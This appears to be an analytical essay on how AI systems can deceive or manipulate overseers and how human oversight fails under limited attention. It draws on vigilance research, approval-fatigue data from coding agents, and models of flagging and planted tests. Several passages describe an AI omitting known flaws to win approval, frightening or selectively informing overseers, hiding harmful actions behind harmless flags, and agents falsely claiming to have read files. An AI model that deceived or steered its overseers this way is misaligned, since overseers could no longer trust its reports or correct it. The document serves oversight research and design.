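Two examples can test where to draw the line. In the first, a system plans to move a clinic's appointment records to a new database. It truthfully tells the overseer that the plan passed all 40 tests. It knows that no test covered cancelled appointments and that the plan will corrupt them, but it leaves this out. The overseer approves the plan.

In the second, the system states the correct chance that the plan will fail and adds a vivid, accurate account of patients who missed treatment after a similar failure elsewhere. The frightened overseer stops the plan. With the payoffs of cases A and B, stopping is the right decision if the risk is 25%, but the overseer should have let the plan continue if the risk is 15%.

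### Intentionally caused false beliefs

Francis Rhys Ward and his co-authors defined deception for causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one agent. Under the version in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a claim if the deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision, the other agent has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe the claim.

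Here, an agent causes an outcome intentionally if the outcome gives it enough reason to choose its policy over an alternative. In one example, a weak defender holds its position so that an attacker will think it is strong and stay away. The defender would retreat if the attacker were certain not to attack, so it intends to prevent the attack by holding its position.

The same test works for the clinic's system. Suppose the overseer were certain to approve the plan. If the system would then mention the cancelled appointments, it left them out to win approval. If the overseer also concludes that the plan is sound, the report is deceptive even though every word is true. But if the system would still leave the appointments out because short reports save effort, the omission isn't intentional and doesn't count as deception, although the overseer is equally uninformed.

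An overseer can also lack important information without holding a false belief. In case A, an overseer who hears nothing and believes there is a 90% chance that the plan is sound is correct, so a silent system doesn't deceive them.

Recent definitions of deception differ on whether they cover reports like the clinic's. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) explicitly includes concealing facts to maintain a belief that the model considers false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes making things up, leaving things out and misleading through true statements, for example by selecting the evidence. But *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies how AI agents influence one another, defines deception as introducing false information into the other agent's reasoning. Read strictly, this definition would exclude the clinic's report, which would fall under the paper's category of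 persuasion because that includes information and framing.

The frightening report causes no false belief as long as the overseer remembers the correct risk. If the story makes them think a 15% risk is 30%, and the system told the story for that purpose, the report is deceptive.

### The fully informed request

Another option is to judge influence by its result. A report informs the overseer if it leads to the request they would make with all the system's information, and manipulates them if it leads to a different one. The clinic's report fails this test because a fully informed overseer would stop the plan. The frightening report passes if the risk is 25% but fails if it is 15%.

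This test covers omissions regardless of the system's intentions, so it fills the main gap in the causal definition. However, it also permits lies that lead to the right request. If the system claimed that a plan with a 25% risk was certain to fail, the overseer would correctly stop the plan, but would no longer be deciding based on the facts. The test also becomes unclear if the influence changes what the overseer wants. A frightened overseer may start to value safety more, and what they would request if fully informed could then depend on whether the designer uses the overseer's old wishes or new ones.

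### The overseer's endorsement

A different approach is to ask whether the overseer would approve of how the system influenced them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It contrasts this with influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, but notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation.

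Few overseers would approve of the clinic's report if they learned what the system had left out and why. Opinions on the frightening report would vary. An overseer who knows they skim routine messages might want vivid warnings, much as a heavy sleeper might want a loud alarm. Another might find such warnings disrespectful.

Graphic images of the dangers of smoking are also a hard case for definitions based on reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. But *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) observes that it isn't clear what counts as bypassing rational deliberation. It cites an argument that these images do so, though it isn't obvious that showing them is manipulation.

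Endorsement has its own weakness, because manipulation can change what people endorse. A system that had won an overseer's complete trust could probably win their approval for its methods too. It is safer to ask the overseer, before any particular plan is at stake, which kinds of influence they accept. They can't foresee every method, so the system would need a cautious default for the ones they miss.

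The three approaches give different answers:

| Dividing line | Selectively true report | Frightening report, 25% risk | Frightening report, 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intentional false belief | Fails if the system omitted the flaw to win approval | Passes if the overseer judges the risk correctly | Passes if the overseer judges the risk correctly |
| Fully informed request | Fails | Passes | Fails |
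| Overseer's prior endorsement | Fails for most overseers | Depends on the overseer | Depends on the overseer |

### Building the line into a system

Causal diagrams can help with the frightening report if the designer draws fear and belief as separate variables:

- report → belief about the plan → stop request
- report → fear → stop request

In their post on human feedback, Ward and colleagues describe manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They suggest removing the intention by using path-specific objectives, which also underlie causal indifference. The designer could let the system gain by changing the overseer's belief about the plan but not by changing their fear. The system would then have no reason to frighten the overseer, though it might still do so as a side effect.

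This would not prevent the clinic's report, which influences the overseer only through their beliefs. It also requires a causal model that separates fear from belief, and real warnings usually affect both. A reader of the post objected to the word "covert" on similar grounds, pointing out that almost any message could appeal to someone's biases or emotions.

A workable rule could combine all three approaches. The system would have to report the facts the overseer needs to make a fully informed request, never aim to create a false belief, and use only the styles of warning that the overseer had accepted in advance. Which facts are needed still depends on the overseer's wishes, so the designer would have to approximate the first requirement, for example by having the system report any fact that could change the request under a reasonable range of wishes. The overseer would also need to review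 the accepted styles from time to time, since a warning that once caught their attention may become routine.

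## Overseers with limited attention

Most examples so far assume that the overseer reads and understands everything the system reports. Real overseers get tired, skim long messages and have other work to do. Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance fits this situation awkwardly, because a designer can reduce lapses simply by showing a tired overseer less information.

### Rare signals and long watches

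In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated the job in a laboratory by projecting a clock hand onto a plain white background, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The hand moved in regular steps, and observers had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

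Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a system that merely tells its users to check its work carefully may not keep them vigilant.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Observers may become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate point out that observers may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data. The remedy depends on the cause, because a break may help an overseer whose mind has wandered, but an overseer who no longer expects trouble needs a reason to expect it.

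People also miss signals because the signals are rare, even when there is no hurry. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites breast cancer screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. Each image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, just as a request for permission to run a command stays there until the overseer answers it. A scrolling log is more like Mackworth's clock.

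Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people become much more likely to miss targets as targets become rarer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

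Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that the effect didn't go away when people were made to wait before answering or were shown which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Studies disagree about whether a second searcher helps.

### Complacency with reliable systems

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does by itself, the less its operators practice and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and affects experts as well as novices.

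Some complacency is a reasonable response to a reliable system. Full information about a plan was worth 0.4 in case A, where 90% of plans are sound, but it would be worth only 0.04 if 99% were sound. If checking a plan takes effort worth 0.05, an overseer would check every plan from the first system and none from the second. Improving the system from 90% to 99% would then raise the human's average payoff only from 0.9 to 0.95, because the overseer would stop catching the remaining flaws.

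### How people supervise AI agents

Coding agents often ask users for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

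If 5 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.5% of commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. An experiment in the same post gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

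Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates compare different people rather than track the same person over time. In Carey and Everitt's terms, each approval of a dangerous command was a lapse of vigilance, because the tester could have read the command.

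Human review would also have added little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

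Anthropic published these results while announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have damaged their own projects. But users' settings are consistent with the results. Among users of the agent, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

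Interviews suggest that developers oversee agents in several ways instead of reading everything they produce. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. As well as reviewing finished work, the developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it and watched it run. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The study can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through.

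### How inattentive approvals could train a system

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approvals could also make later systems harder to oversee. Developers often use people's feedback and approval to train or evaluate agents, and a tired overseer may accept any explanation that reads smoothly. If training rewards that approval, agents become more likely to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which encourage the next overseer to check even less carefully.

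The earlier example of an overseer who checks 60% of clean logs shows how such a loop could start. At that rate, admitting a failure earns 0.5 and hiding it earns 0.4. If fatigue cuts the checks to 40%, hiding earns 0.6, so training favours hiding. The logs then look cleaner, which gives the overseer less reason to check them.

Researchers have measured only parts of this loop. Anthropic's testers were less careful after many prompts, and Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make wrong answers harder to spot. Neither study retrained a system on tired people's approvals and then checked whether its next overseers became less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiment and call the loop "potential".

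Their broader claim, that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills oversight requires, also relies on related evidence. Some of it comes from studies of other activities, such as a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They propose tracking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could support or weaken the case for the loop. They also say that preference-based training can support oversight only if developers audit approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

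### When an adviser should withhold information

If overseers can't take in everything, a system that wants the best decisions from them might do better to tell them less. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies an adviser who chooses what information to make available to a decision-maker, who then chooses how much of it to learn. Both want a good decision, but the decision-maker also dislikes the effort of processing information, which the adviser disregards.

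They prove that full information is always best if and only if the decision involves a single issue. If the only question is whether a plan is sound or flawed, information can only help tell the two apart, so making more of it available does no harm. With several issues, the person may put their effort into the wrong ones, and the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by withholding some information.

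The same economists' *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) illustrates this with a teacher and a student. The answer to each exam question is "true" (1), "false" (−1) or "uncertain" (0). The student can give any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of the distance from the correct answer. Learning takes effort, equal to a constant κ times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after. If the three answers are equally likely and κ is 0.68, the model gives these results:

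| What the teacher makes available | What the student learns | Average loss on the exam | Loss plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct answer | Only whether an answer leans true or false | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| The same, but with an eighth of the true and false answers marked "uncertain" | Everything available | 0.08 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the student saves effort by never singling out the uncertain questions, and always answers 2/3 or −2/3. In the second row, this shortcut would support answers of only about 0.58 and −0.58, which is no longer worth the effort saved, so the student learns all three labels and loses much less on the exam. When attention takes more effort, the teacher does best by emphasising only the positive or negative side of the uncertain answers instead of downplaying the extreme ones.

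The student does better on the exam but is worse off once effort is counted, and might reasonably object. An overseer might object too, especially because the teacher mislabels some answers. The student in the model knows the labelling policy and can allow for it, but an overseer who didn't know it would form false beliefs.

Cases A and B involve only one issue, so in this model the system should report everything. But this result also assumes that the effort of paying attention depends on how much someone learns, not on where they learn it. If some sources are quicker to read than others, withholding information can help even with a single issue.

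Suppose the overseer in case A can read a full log that reveals any flaw, and reading it takes 0.2 of effort per plan. Since the log is worth 0.4, they read it every time and the human averages 0.9, not counting the effort. Suppose the system also offers the automatic check from earlier, which flags 80% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones and takes almost no effort to read. The overseer still reads the log for flagged plans, but not for unflagged ones, where reading it would add only 0.09, less than the effort it takes. As a result, the overseer approves the 2% of plans that are flawed but unflagged, and the human's average falls to 0.82.

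Making the log easier to read would be better than removing the check, which is what a designer who cared only about outcomes would do. If reading the log took an effort of 0.05, the overseer would read it for every plan even with the check, and the average would return to 0.9 without anyone hiding anything.

Given these results, a report is sufficient only if the overseer makes the right request after reading as much of it as they are likely to read. A report can contain every material fact and still lead to the wrong request if the overseer stops reading too soon.

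### Flags and the penalty for leaving something out

The system can save overseers' attention by flagging the actions that most need review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 5 of them are harmful. The system flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones, which gives 4.5 + 49.75, or about 54 flags. A reviewer who reads 40 flagged actions can expect to see about 3.3 harmful ones (40 × 4.5 / 54.25), compared with 0.2 among 40 actions chosen at random.

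Flags also raise the proportion of harmful actions among those the reviewer reads from 0.5% to 8.3%, so the reviewer should be less likely to overlook them. But the reviewer still has to recognise the harm, and one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop only 0.45 of the 3.3 harmful actions.

How many actions the system flags depends on its penalties. Let m be the penalty for not flagging a harmful action and c the penalty for flagging a harmless one. If an action has a probability p of being harmful, staying silent has an expected penalty of pm, and flagging it has an expected penalty of (1 − p)c. The system therefore does better by flagging when

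p > c / (c + m).

If the system is penalized only for omissions, c is 0 and it gains by flagging everything that has any chance of being harmful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes a similar situation in network security, where analysts sift through large numbers of alerts, most of which are false alarms.

Suppose the system can sort the day's actions into five groups of about 13, 26, 15, 249 and 697. The chance that an action is harmful is 26% in the first group, then 2.9%, 1.6%, 0.16% and 0.01%. The first three groups make up the 54 flags above. The reviewer reads up to 40 flags in no particular order:

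| Penalty for an omission, m | Penalty for a needless flag, c | Flags actions with a risk above | Number of flags | Harmful actions flagged | Harmful actions the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5% | 13 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 49 | 1 | 2% | 39 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 99 | 1 | 1% | 54 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.1% | 303 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Any | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.2 |

A higher penalty for omissions always increases the number of harmful actions flagged. But once there are more flags than the reviewer can read, raising the penalty reduces the number of harmful actions the reviewer sees. A designer should therefore set the penalty, c, according to how much the reviewer can read, and change it if the reviewer's workload changes.

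If the system also states the risk of each flagged action, the reviewer can start with the riskiest. Provided the stated risks are accurate, the reviewer then sees about 4.3 harmful actions even if the system flags all 1,000. The penalty for omissions, m, works only when someone discovers the harm. If only a tenth of missed harms are discovered, m has to be 490 to have the same effect as 49 would if all of them were.

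### Planted test cases

A deployer can slip known errors into the material a reviewer reads and see whether the reviewer catches them. Many countries require something like this at airports, where software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets.

In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 practice displays and showed the students afterwards where the T had been. Students found more of the real targets in these blocks, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

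Planted targets helped students find only similar targets. When students searched for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Planting deleted files in an agent's work might therefore help a reviewer notice deletions but not a data leak. A deployer would have to vary the planted errors and keep adding new kinds, and could still miss a type of harm nobody had thought of.

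Planted cases also take up reading time. If 10 of the reviewer's 40 items are planted, the 30 real ones contain 2.5 harmful actions instead of 3.3. The reviewer catches more real harm only if the planted cases raise the share of harmful actions the reviewer recognises by more than a third, for example from 60% to above 80%.

Even when planted cases don't improve detection, they measure how well the reviewer is doing, which approval rates can't. Many are needed, because a reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful actions would still catch all ten in a set of ten 11% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. The planted action must also be harmless if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's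 study, where only the text of the prompt changed.

### Summaries, batches and rotation

Reading selectively is better than reading everything quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline answers or the system's known weaknesses.

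An agent can also reduce the number of decisions by presenting a whole piece of work for review instead of asking about each step. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with decisions of this size, but it may also be that users reject a plan for reasons of taste and a command only when it looks dangerous. Reviewing a finished batch comes too late for steps that can't be undone, so the agent would still have to ask about those in advance.

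A summary with details on request lets the overseer spend time where it is needed, but only if the summary gives them a reason to look further. The agents that Smyth and colleagues studied often claimed to have read every file when they hadn't. An overseer who opened the details only when a summary mentioned a problem would not have checked those reviews. Software outside the agent could write part of the summary from the record, for example by listing the files the agent never opened, so that the overseer would see the gap even if the agent didn't mention it.

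Rotating reviewers can limit the decline in vigilance over a long session. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But rotation can't make reviewers better than they are when fresh, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If two fresh reviewers checked every command and their misses were unrelated, they would catch about 31%. After a handover, the new reviewer also may not know what the last one saw or why they approved it.

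For some actions, it is safer not to rely on an overseer's attention. If software blocks every action that lacks evidence of safety, a distracted overseer causes a delay instead of an accident.

### Letting the system choose what its overseer sees

Flags, rankings and summaries all give the system influence over what the overseer reads. *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a summary by UCLA Economics, describes the same problem in online shopping, where a retailer influences what customers pay attention to, and so what they buy, by choosing which product information to display. A ban on lying doesn't solve this. In the model from *Attention Manipulation* (2017), a seller who must be truthful may still be able to hide unwelcome information from a buyer.

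In the example with 1,000 actions, a system that gains when its actions go ahead could flag 50 harmless ones and none of the 5 harmful ones. The reviewer would find nothing wrong in the 40 they read, and the flags would look like ordinary caution. An overseer who sees only the flags can't tell such a system from one whose actions are all safe.

The reviewer could guard against this by reading 30 flagged actions and 10 chosen at random from the rest. With an honest system, they would see 2.5 harmful actions a day instead of 3.3. With the dishonest one, they would have about a 5% chance each day of finding a hidden harmful action, and a 96% chance of finding at least one in 60 days. The random checks would therefore prevent little harm on any one day, but they can reveal concealment that persists. Because each hidden action has only about a 1% chance of discovery, a penalty would have to be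 about 100 times what the system gains by hiding the action to deter it.

An AI system could leave a fact out of a report either to help the overseer concentrate or to win approval. The report would look the same in both cases, which makes concealment harder to judge. It is safer for the designer to decide in advance which kinds of fact the system should leave out, and to keep the full record where an auditor can read it. A separate program that isn't rewarded for approvals could choose what to show, though it may overlook the same facts as the first system.

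Anthropic's classifier is a program of this kind, and it decides which actions go ahead as well as which ones reach the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice works only if users have few enough of these reviews to read each one properly.
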